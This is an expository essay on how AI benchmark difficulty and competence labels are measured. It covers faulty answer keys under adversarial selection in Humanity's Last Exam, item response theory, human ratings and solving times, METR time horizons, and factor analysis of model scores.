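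RM-Bench, one of the preference benchmarks, shows that items labelled hard can have more faulty answer keys than those labelled easy. The method flagged 15% of its easy chat items and 32% of its hard ones. The difference was much smaller for mathematics items, at 2% for easy and 3% for hard. In the hard chat items, the key marks a short response as better than a detailed one containing a deliberate factual error. Sometimes the short response is so brief that the detailed one is arguably still better, so a model can lose marks for a reasonable judgement.

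A model that agrees with wrong answer keys unusually often may have seen them in training. On the flagged preference items, one model that specialises in judging responses matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suspect contamination or excessive tuning to public benchmarks, though the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

### Adversarial selection

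Some benchmark makers go further than labelling items by difficulty and keep only those that chosen models get wrong, a practice called adversarial selection. This prevents a new benchmark from being too easy from the start, but it also raises the share of items with incorrect answer keys.

Suppose experts write 1,000 draft questions, and 50 have wrong answer keys. A strong model answers 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly and gets 95 wrong. On 48 of the 50 faulty questions, its answer differs from the key and is also marked wrong. The makers keep only the 143 questions marked wrong. Since 48 of these are faulty, the error rate rises from 5% in the drafts to 34% in the benchmark.

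When benchmark makers keep only the questions that a filter model fails, the share of faulty questions among those kept rises as models improve. If about 5% of the drafts are faulty and the model fails nearly all of them, 9% of the kept questions will be faulty when the model also fails half of the sound ones, and about half will be faulty when it fails only 5% of the sound ones. A random sample of the drafts would still show an error rate of around 5%, so the makers need to check the questions they keep.

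The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built from questions that experts around the world submitted. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before submission, each question went to several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

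Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter and went to human reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and 95% of those passed, about a quarter of the 13,000 questions would have been faulty. The real proportion is unknown, partly because some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, but the calculation shows how many faulty questions the reviewers may have had to catch. The rules did not require them to verify a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. The final benchmark has 2,500 questions.

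Phan and colleagues later estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was 18%, or 25% if they relied on one reviewer per question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* describes an outside audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for science, which used both human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published literature. The 29% applies only to biology and chemistry questions.

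These percentages measure somewhat different things. An expert can disagree with a correct answer, and an answer that conflicts with one published paper may agree with another. But physics questions have errors too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 HLE physics questions, in which 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. The review also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One on metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses it is marked wrong.

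### Corrected versions of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and the original team announced HLE-Rolling, a version it would keep revising. The most extensive correction is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and its worked solution, while several models made repeated attempts at it. In-house experts then decided whether to accept the question. If a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections.

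Zhai and colleagues accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the worked solution, which does not affect scores. The test results give a better estimate of how many questions received a new wording or key. Each model's score rose about a quarter as much on the full set as on those questions, which implies that they made up roughly 26% of it.

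One correction concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer key was "less than 1" because of small numerical differences between computer operations, but in theory the rate is exactly 1. A model that applied the method correctly would have answered 1 and been marked wrong, which is the kind of failure the filter selected.

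The corrections raised the scores of the models tested, which date from 2025 and early 2026, by about 8 to 11 points. On the corrected questions alone, the models scored 8% to 20% with the original wording and answer keys and 43% to 52% with the corrected versions. Their overall order did not change, but some gaps narrowed. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. The true gain in scores may be a little smaller, because model answers helped to identify and repair the errors, so some of the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

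### Hard for which models?

Even if every answer key is right, adversarial selection defines a difficult question as one that particular models failed on a particular date, so using that difficulty as evidence about a field is circular. A grid question that requires reading a value from a badly scanned chart might defeat every model in the filter, although an apprentice could answer it. The filter might also exclude a demanding derivation that models answer correctly because it appears in many textbooks. Both results describe the models accurately, but neither shows how much engineering the question requires. Xpertbench, which also looked for tasks that challenge leading models, has the same problem.

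IRT makes difficulty estimates depend less on which models the benchmark's makers test, but only if items keep roughly the same relative difficulty for all models. Paquin and Jain tested this on MMLU in two ways, first by comparing 99 older models, such as Llama 2, with 606 newer ones, such as Llama 3. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832, whereas measurement error alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.967. After correcting for that error, about a quarter of the variation in difficulty was not shared by the two groups. Both groups are now old, and the comparison does not show how much further difficulties have shifted for today's models.

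They then grouped models by overall ability and checked whether, within each group, some model families were more likely than others to get a given item right. Noticeable differences from Llama models of similar ability appeared in 30% of items for the Yi family, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. These proportions were about seven percentage points higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects. Many of the models are variants of a few base models, so a quirk of one base model could recur across its whole family. Still, a benchmark with many items that favour Llama would make Llama models look more capable than equally capable models from other families.

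The usual reply is that a scale based on models is what a benchmark needs if its purpose is to compare models. Someone choosing between two models wants questions that separate them reliably, and how hard people find those questions is irrelevant. Li and colleagues provide some support for this view. When they split WinoGrande's items into random halves, rankings by estimated ability correlated at 0.981 between the halves, against 0.943 for rankings by raw score. The improvement on their other four benchmarks was smaller, at most 0.011. Rankings by ability also agreed much better than rankings by raw score across two chemistry tests, one at college level and one at high school level (0.904 against 0.439).

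The scale also worked reasonably well for models that Li and colleagues had not used to fit it. When they excluded the Mixtral family from the fit, the average error in predicting a model's score on a science benchmark rose from about 3.2 points to 4.4. For models released after those used in the fit, the score error was again about 4.4 points, but the average error in estimated ability rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126. A benchmark maker could therefore use such a scale for a while and refit it as new models appear.

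This reply justifies using model-based difficulty to choose and weight items, provided that the makers check the answer keys and look for items that favour one model family, but it does not establish that items labelled hard require more expertise in the field. Suppose the makers of a grid-protection benchmark picked its 40 hardest questions because models like B had failed them. If model A beats model B on those questions, the result shows only that A succeeds where models like B fail. Calling this advanced competence in grid protection requires evidence that the questions are also hard for engineers, or at least that engineers need more expertise to answer them.

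## Human ratings and human performance as measures of difficulty

The grid-protection benchmark's developers can estimate how hard each question is for engineers by asking engineers to rate it, applying a rule such as counting reasoning steps, or having engineers attempt it. Having engineers attempt the questions costs the most, so most difficulty levels are based on ratings or rules.

### Ratings, reasoning steps and exam stages

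In 2025, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues published ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, each labelled "basic" or "advanced". These labels are based on judgements about the questions, not on how anyone performed. The team also had 19 chemists answer some of the questions, and on average the best models outscored the best chemist.

*AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) had three raters label each of 150 multiple-choice questions on Arabic grammar, spelling and related skills as easy, medium or hard, and used the majority label. Across 35 models, median accuracy was 58% on the 50 easy questions, 50% on the 74 medium ones and 54% on the 26 hard ones. The leading models' accuracy fell modestly, from about 76% on easy questions to 69% on hard ones, but Qwen3-8B-Base scored 50% on medium questions and 73% on hard ones. Earlier screening may have made the levels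 less distinct. The team had kept only questions that native speakers without specialist training found challenging, so even the "easy" ones had given fluent speakers some trouble.

Counting reasoning steps looks more objective than asking people to rate difficulty. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) used this method for IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 items on Indian financial regulation. An easy item takes one step, such as finding a deadline in a passage. A medium item combines several clauses or needs a calculation, and a hard item spans several regulations or needs complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to medium to hard for only three of the twelve models. If the labels had no bearing on accuracy, about two models would still have shown this pattern, because three levels can come in six orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest fall, from 83.1% to 68.8%,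 though strict marking of answer formats may account for part of it.

Task type was a better guide to difficulty than the number of steps. Numerical reasoning was the hardest of IndiaFinBench's four task types for the models, which averaged 67% on it. It was also the hardest for the one person who tried the benchmark, a university-educated adult with no background in finance or law. Of the 60 medium and hard items this person answered, they got 9 of the 16 numerical ones right, compared with 39 of the other 44. One person's results are weak evidence, but they suggest that people and models can agree on which types of task are hard even when the number of steps doesn't predict difficulty.

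Professional exams offer difficulty levels that an outside body has already defined. Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026) modelled part of their financial benchmark, *FINESSE-Bench*, on the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. Level 1 covers the foundations, Level 2 applies them to cases, and Level 3 covers portfolio and private wealth management. All 31 models in the main results did worse at Level 3 than at Level 1, which supports the labels much better than the results from the other two benchmarks do. It is less clear that Level 2 falls between them in difficulty, because only 13 models declined at both steps. Another 11 did slightly better at Level 2 than at Level 1, and the remaining seven did better at Level 3 than at Level 2.

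Level 2 was about as easy as Level 1 for the 11 models that improved on it. These models were all fairly strong, and they gained at most 3.8 points, so chance could account for most of the gains. Some weaker models dropped by 15 to 30 points. Question length could explain much of this difference, since the average question has 348 characters at Level 1 and 2,965 at Level 2. A weak model might be able to do the finance but fail to keep track of a long case. Stanishevskii and colleagues argue that the uneven pattern is not a flaw, because each level tests a somewhat different set of competences. That is plausible, but it also means that a drop between levels can't be attributed to harder finance alone.

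### Comparing difficulty item by item

Averages for three difficulty levels are a crude test. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared human measures with the difficulty of individual items. They estimated item difficulty with IRT from the answers of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets. For the comparison they used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

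Most of the correlations were close to zero. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length on MATH (a set of competition problems), and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. Neither measure worked consistently. The number of steps had a correlation of −0.08 on MATH, and longer answers went with slightly easier items (−0.28) on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the team could also test Bloom levels and expert ratings of easy, medium and hard. All the correlations on ARC were positive but weak.

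The model-based estimates seem sound. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten groups by estimated difficulty and tested newer models that had not been used to make the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest.

However, the study is weaker evidence about human difficulty than its conclusion suggests, because none of its measures is the share of people who answered an item correctly. Answer length and school grade are proxies for difficulty. Grade reflects when pupils are taught a topic more than how many of them get a question wrong, so a science question for nine-year-olds may be harder for them than a question for fourteen-year-olds is for that age group.

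The result is more favourable for MATH-500, a 500-problem sample from MATH whose problems carry human difficulty levels from 1 to 5. Qu and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from the answers of 140 models and found that the median estimate generally rose with the human level, both overall and within most subjects. The exceptions were level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. With seven subjects and five levels, each combination has only about 14 problems on average, so a few unusual problems could produce such exceptions.

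This result is compatible with Kordi and colleagues' result. They took their MATH data from a public leaderboard that used only level 5 problems, so they could not test the five levels. A measure that separates level 1 from level 5 may be useless for ordering problems within level 5. Qu and colleagues also found that estimated difficulty varied more at higher human levels. A level 5 label is therefore a fairly poor predictor of whether a model will fail a particular problem, although it gives some indication of how hard the average problem in the group is.

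### Four explanations for the mismatch

Human levels could fail to match model results for several reasons, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The ratings are noisy | New raters disagree with the old ones, and averaging more ratings improves the match |
| There are too few hard items | The pattern changes when the makers add more items of the same kind |
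| Models have memorised some hard items | Their advantage disappears on newly written items of the same level |
| People and models find different things hard | The mismatch persists with reliable human data and many new items |

Noise can weaken a correlation, but the reliability of the ratings limits how much. If two independent sets of ratings correlate at 0.5, the highest expected correlation between either set and a perfectly measured difficulty is √0.5, or about 0.71. Noise alone would therefore reduce a perfect correlation to 0.1 only if the ratings were nearly random. Rating noise also cannot explain the results for answer length, which is measured directly.

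AraLingBench has only 26 hard questions, so the standard error of one model's score on them could reach 9.8 points, more than twice the four-point difference between the medium and hard medians. Testing more models would not help much, because all 35 models answered the same questions. If a few of those questions happened to be easy for models, most of the scores would rise together.

Zbib and colleagues favour explanations based on training data. They suggest that the hard questions may use constructions or vocabulary common in that data, while the medium ones more often require combining several pieces of information. They did not test this, but could do so by writing new hard questions about the same grammatical rules, some with common vocabulary and some with rare. If models did well only on the questions with common vocabulary, familiarity would be the better explanation.

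A medical exam question shows how a real difference could arise between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. A woman wants a copper contraceptive coil, and the candidate must pick the condition in her history that rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The reasoning is trivial for anyone who knows the rule, but few courses teach it, and some of the other options sound more alarming. People find the question hard because they rarely come across the rule, but it probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on a large share of the medical literature.

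These explanations can all be true of the same benchmark. It makes sense to check the number of items and the agreement between raters first, since both are easy to check, before concluding that models have an unusual profile of abilities.

### Experts against non-experts: GPQA

Having people attempt the questions measures difficulty without relying on their opinions. The best-known example is GPQA (Rein et al., 2023), whose main set has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Equally qualified people from other fields scored only 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would score 25%.

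The gap between experts' and non-experts' scores is more informative than either score alone. Both groups do badly on a question that is poorly worded or has a wrong answer key. A question that experts usually get right and other capable people usually get wrong probably does require knowledge of the field. Calling the grid benchmark's hard questions advanced would require this kind of evidence.

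Human performance is much stronger evidence of difficulty for a set of questions than for a single one. One requirement for inclusion in GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, was that most of the three non-experts who tried a question got it wrong. A question that half of all such non-experts could answer would still meet that requirement half the time.

GPQA also shows how quickly a human measure of difficulty can stop predicting model failures. GPT-4 scored 39% on the main set when the benchmark appeared. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts the company had recruited to answer Diamond, and by late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92%. Leading models are now close to Diamond's ceiling, even though its questions still require expertise from people.

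### How long a skilled person takes

For practical work, the time a skilled person needs is often a more natural measure of difficulty than a pass rate. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, records annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would take to fix each one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people as they work on tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI model then attempts the tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. In a simple form, the curve is

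P = σ(a(log H − log t))

where t is the human time, a sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, and H is the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it should succeed half the time. This is the two-parameter IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of the estimated difficulty. A horizon of two hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

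Measuring difficulty by human time makes results easy to understand, but it assumes that tasks of equal length are equally hard for models. GPT-5's results contradict this assumption. Its time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at each task had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Human time predicted GPT-5's average success rate on these tasks reasonably well, but it was a poor predictor of success on most individual tasks.

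In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to test the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He let the data determine the shape of the relationship. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly harder for models than tasks that take a few minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

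The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler points out that averaging only the successful attempts ignores people who gave up or failed. Including their attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successful times implied. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double was much more stable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human time is therefore better for tracking progress than for measuring what a model can do in absolute terms. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could distort the doubling rate as well.

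When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it also noted in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the latest models already succeeded on all but relatively few tasks. Estimates for these models therefore depend heavily on a small number of long tasks and on the method of analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier models, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

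METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what can be measured, but timing people on them is expensive. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements, so they share the weaknesses of expert ratings.

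Two tasks that take a researcher the same number of hours can differ greatly in difficulty for a model if software can verify the result of only one of them. Models continued to improve quickly on work that software can check, such as coding, but were weaker on open-ended tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

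### Asking language models how hard people will find an item

Timing or testing people is slow, so some researchers have asked language models to predict human difficulty instead. Exam boards' data is a good way to check these predictions because it shows how thousands of candidates did on each question.

In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had 12 models rate the difficulty of questions from two American licensing exams, one for doctors and one for physician assistants. The most accurate model was Claude Opus 5, whose rankings had a correlation with the questions' difficulty of 0.44 for the doctors' exam and 0.49 for the other. This is a clear improvement on the correlation of about 0.25 that the best system in a 2024 competition achieved on the doctors' exam, but it still leaves most of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

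The team then gave Claude Opus 5 several hundred questions along with their actual difficulty and had it write guidance for rating the others. The copper coil question comes from this guidance, which attributes difficulty to rare facts, misleading clues and several defensible options, and gives little weight to length. With the guidance, models used more of the rating scale. Without it, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models placed no question on the doctors' exam above the 68th percentile of difficulty. But the guidance did not consistently improve how models ranked the questions, and all five commercial models ranked them slightly worse.

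Older models were worse at rating the difficulty of questions from a broader exam. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared ten models' ratings with official difficulty figures for 1,031 questions from Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Even with each model's best prompt, the correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error than any model's ratings did. The models mostly erred by rating questions too easy. OpenAI's o3 did so in all but two of its 3,232 most extreme errors.

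Predictions of difficulty can be much better when researchers fit them to people's actual results. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of primary-school mathematics and reading in which a language model rated features of each question and a statistical model learned how those features related to pupils' performance. The resulting predictions had correlations of up to 0.87 with actual difficulty. This method still needs data from people, and no comparable set of features exists for medicine. For a new specialist benchmark, a language model's ratings may help researchers decide which questions to test on people first, but they are a poor substitute for that testing.

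### Questions that experts cannot solve

Human measures of difficulty also stop working when problems are too hard for people. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, argue that difficulty labels lose their meaning once people can no longer distinguish a hard problem from an ambiguous or badly posed one. An expert who has failed to solve a problem may call it very hard when it has no answer, and solving times don't help because nobody finishes.

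Their alternative is to infer a question's difficulty from which models fail it, much as in IRT. One model writes a question and its own answer, and the question is kept only if the other models find no valid fault in either. Other models then attempt it. People settle disputes about specific points, such as whether a counterexample refutes a step in a proof, without having to solve the whole problem. In a trial with eight models on mathematics, the rankings were stable and agreed well with those from conventional benchmarks.

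This approach suits mathematics and programming, where a short, checkable point can expose an error. It is less suitable for questions such as whether a hospital should promote a difficult clinician. Like any measure based only on models' results, it also doesn't relate difficulty to human expertise. Experts can still answer the questions in most domain benchmarks. Engineers can solve questions about relay settings, for example, so the makers of a grid benchmark can measure how hard those questions are for engineers.

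### Choosing a measure for the purpose

The right measure depends on what a benchmark's designers want its difficulty levels to show. Exam stage supports claims about a curriculum, for example that a model does well on the material for an entry-level qualification. The gap between expert and non-expert scores is the most direct evidence that a set of questions requires specialist knowledge. Ratings and step counts work best as a plan for writing items of varied difficulty. Results from people or models can then confirm or correct the planned levels.

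Human time is most useful for estimating the value of work. Suppose the easy, medium and hard grid questions take an engineer 6 minutes, 30 minutes and 2 hours each. The 200 questions represent 120 hours of work, and the 40 hard ones account for 80 of those hours. A model that gets 95% of the easy questions right, 80% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones scores 81.5% overall, but its correct answers account for only about 61% of the hours. An employer would probably care more about the second figure, though it leaves out the time needed to find and fix wrong answers. METR's times come from people new to the task, so an engineer who already knows the network might need fewer hours.

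None of these measures reliably predicts which items a particular model will fail, so benchmark makers need to run models on the items to find out. Zbib and colleagues recommend setting difficulty levels with both human annotation and a trial on representative models. Keeping the two results as separate labels would be more informative than merging them, because items whose labels differ are the ones most worth checking for memorised answers, misleading formats and faulty answer keys.

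## Score patterns: whether competence labels separate different abilities

If two competence labels name different abilities, some models should be relatively good at one and some at the other. Benchmark developers can test this by splitting the questions under each label into two halves. In the grid-protection benchmark, for example, scores on the two fault-diagnosis halves should correlate more strongly with each other across many models than with scores on the relay-settings halves. This difference should remain after controlling for each model's overall performance.

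The second condition matters because models differ so much in overall ability. Suppose a model's score on each half is the sum of three independent parts: its overall ability, a strength or weakness specific to the label, and chance. If their standard deviations across models are G, S and E, two halves with the same label correlate at (G² + S²)/(G² + S² + E²), and two halves with different labels at G²/(G² + S² + E²). With S and E both at 4 percentage points, the correlations are:

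| Models in the sample | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Very different overall (G = 16) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Similar overall (G = 4) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Either sample, with overall ability removed | 0.50 | 0 |

The label-specific strengths are equally large in every row, but they are easy to miss in the first. A sample that runs from small models to frontier ones will make almost any two labels look alike, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly across children of all ages because both increase with age.

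### How factor analysis works

With more than a few labels, researchers usually turn to factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations. It has five steps:

1. Make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. Choose the number of factors. A common method keeps only those that account for more variation than factors extracted from random data of the same size.
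4. Estimate each test's loading on each factor, which is how strongly the test depends on it.
5. Check whether tests that load on the same factor also share a label.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic factor model as x = Lf + e, where x is a language model's list of scores, f is its standing on each factor, L is the table of loadings, and e is the error specific to each test. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. A noticeably higher correlation suggests that the two tests share something besides that factor.

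In exploratory factor analysis, the software estimates all the loadings and the researchers name the factors afterwards. Paquin and Jain object that this makes the factors a product of the analysis and not a hypothesis that the data could reject. In confirmatory analysis, researchers decide in advance which tests depend on which factor, for example by following the benchmark's labels, and then check how well that model fits the data. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the bifactor model, a version that separates what a label adds from overall ability by making every item depend on a general factor and on one narrower factor unrelated to the general one.

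### From three factors to one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to apply factor analysis to language models. It used the scores of 29 models, many from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. Three factors explained 82% of the variation, and the team named these abilities comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning.

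These factors only partly matched the labels a cognitive scientist on the team had given the tasks. Mathematics loaded on reasoning, as expected. But two tasks labelled deductive reasoning loaded only weakly on it, while BBQ, a test of social bias, had one of the highest loadings. At least three of the language-modelling tasks shared a scoring measure that the other tasks did not use, so the language-modelling factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The fit was also poor, with an RMSEA of 0.26 against a conventional limit of about 0.08.

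Studies of more models have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023) analyzed 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation, plus a narrower one that combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

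Percentages like these are weaker evidence against separate abilities than they seem. If every pair of p tests has correlation r, the largest component accounts for (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the variation. For ten tests that correlate at only 0.6, that is 64%, and narrower abilities could account for much of the remaining 36%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a possible example. Besides one large component, there was a second of borderline significance that seemed to combine strength in agentic tasks with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics.

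### Model size and the structured capabilities model

Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Unlike people, models have a known number of parameters (the values adjusted in training), and models with more parameters do better on most tasks. He used results for 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis, the main factor explained 72% of the shared variation, and models' scores on it tended to rise with size.

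His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as something that influences capabilities, which in turn influence scores:

f = w log n + u, and x′ = Lf + e

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how much each capability grows with size, and u is the part that size doesn't explain. The scores x′ are transformed to account for guessing and for accuracy, which tends to rise in an S-shaped curve. This version gave three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Roughly, the first covers simple counting and parsing, the second covers sarcasm and everyday judgements about causes, and the third covers keeping track of many steps.

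Kearns's results don't quite establish his conclusion that the general factor is illusory. When he transformed the scores in the same way but left size out, the factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. So the transformation, rather than the information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Controlling for size lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of similar size, those that are good at one subtask still tend to be good at others. Size explains part of the correlation, and differences in training probably explain another part.

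The evidence that the new model predicts better is also weak. When Kearns held out one subtask at a time, the new model's average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). The new model would also be difficult to use on the leading proprietary language models, because companies rarely publish their parameter counts.

### Testing the labels directly

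A simpler approach checks whether benchmarks in the same existing category rank models more similarly than benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI did this for 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. The difference is in the expected direction but modest. Epoch AI did not control for the models' overall ability, which could hide a larger difference.

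Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. Model rankings agreed about as well between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks as between benchmarks that shared one of those labels. Summarisation was the only capability label that was distinct from the others.

For each pair of benchmarks, they then used item response theory to predict individual withheld answers, first with one shared ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. If the labels name different abilities, separate estimates should improve predictions more for pairs with different labels, but they did not. The average improvement in AUROC was 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and 0.002 for two knowledge benchmarks.

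The method can detect a difference where there is one. The improvement was 0.062 for a refusal benchmark, which tests whether a model declines harmful requests, paired with an over-refusal benchmark, which tests whether it also declines harmless ones. Even so, the two benchmarks may not measure separate abilities, because stricter models tend to do well on the first and badly on the second. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which analyses 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, treats the two as opposite ends of a single factor, refusal strictness. It finds three separable factors overall, so language models' scores don't always reduce to a single factor.

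Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared competence label. They also found that BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks, which fits the earlier factor analysis. In one BBQ question, the model reads only that Maria and John go to the gym together and is then asked which of them is strong. It could wrongly answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

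Like Epoch AI, Desai and colleagues did not remove overall ability. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, removed it for Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions have eight subject labels such as chemistry and engineering. They tested 29 models on 428 text-only multiple-choice questions and estimated a single ability for each model. The remaining correlations between questions were almost the same whether or not the questions shared a subject. Subject explained 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers, compared with an average of 3.1% in simulated data with only one ability.

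The study could have missed abilities that were closely correlated. In simulations where the subjects drew on two or three abilities correlated at 0.8, the more sensitive of these tests detected them 79% of the time, but at a correlation of 0.9 it did so only about a third of the time. The median correlation between models' scores in different subjects was 0.43, lower than the 0.68 a single ability would typically produce, which suggests that more than one ability may be involved. Sharma and colleagues therefore allow for small differences between subjects but reject using subject scores as evidence of distinct capabilities. Wrong answer keys, which are common in this benchmark, could also have obscured real differences.

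### What a theory of abilities adds

Whether a correlation of 0.8 between relay settings and fault diagnosis is too high is hard to judge without knowing how the two should be related. An engineer who does not understand relay settings cannot diagnose many faults, so a high correlation might be right. Cronbach and Meehl call a set of such expected relations, among abilities and between abilities and test scores, a nomological network. Freiesleben argues that researchers should set one out before they design a benchmark.

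His example is reasoning, which already has a place in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor that explains why the capabilities correlate. Reasoning is defined by its relations to several tasks and to neighbouring capabilities such as working memory. A benchmark made only of number sequences would therefore cover too little of reasoning, even if models' scores on it were consistent.

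A network for grid protection might predict that many models do well on relay settings but fail on fault diagnosis, and that few do the reverse. It might also predict that training a model on relay manuals would help it more with settings than with diagnosis. If either prediction turned out to be false, the makers would have a reason to revise the labels or the questions. A network also helps identify cases where low agreement is harmless. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate. Professional competence may be a similar composite.

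The main objection is that theories of human abilities may not fit language models. Kearns considers it misguided to impose them from above because models, unlike people, may have seen the test during training and follow scaling laws that predict their scores from their size. Ilić and Gignac provide some evidence for the objection, since they could not get an acceptable fit when they divided the tests by abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Models are also an odd population to study because companies choose which ones to release and new models quickly replace old ones.

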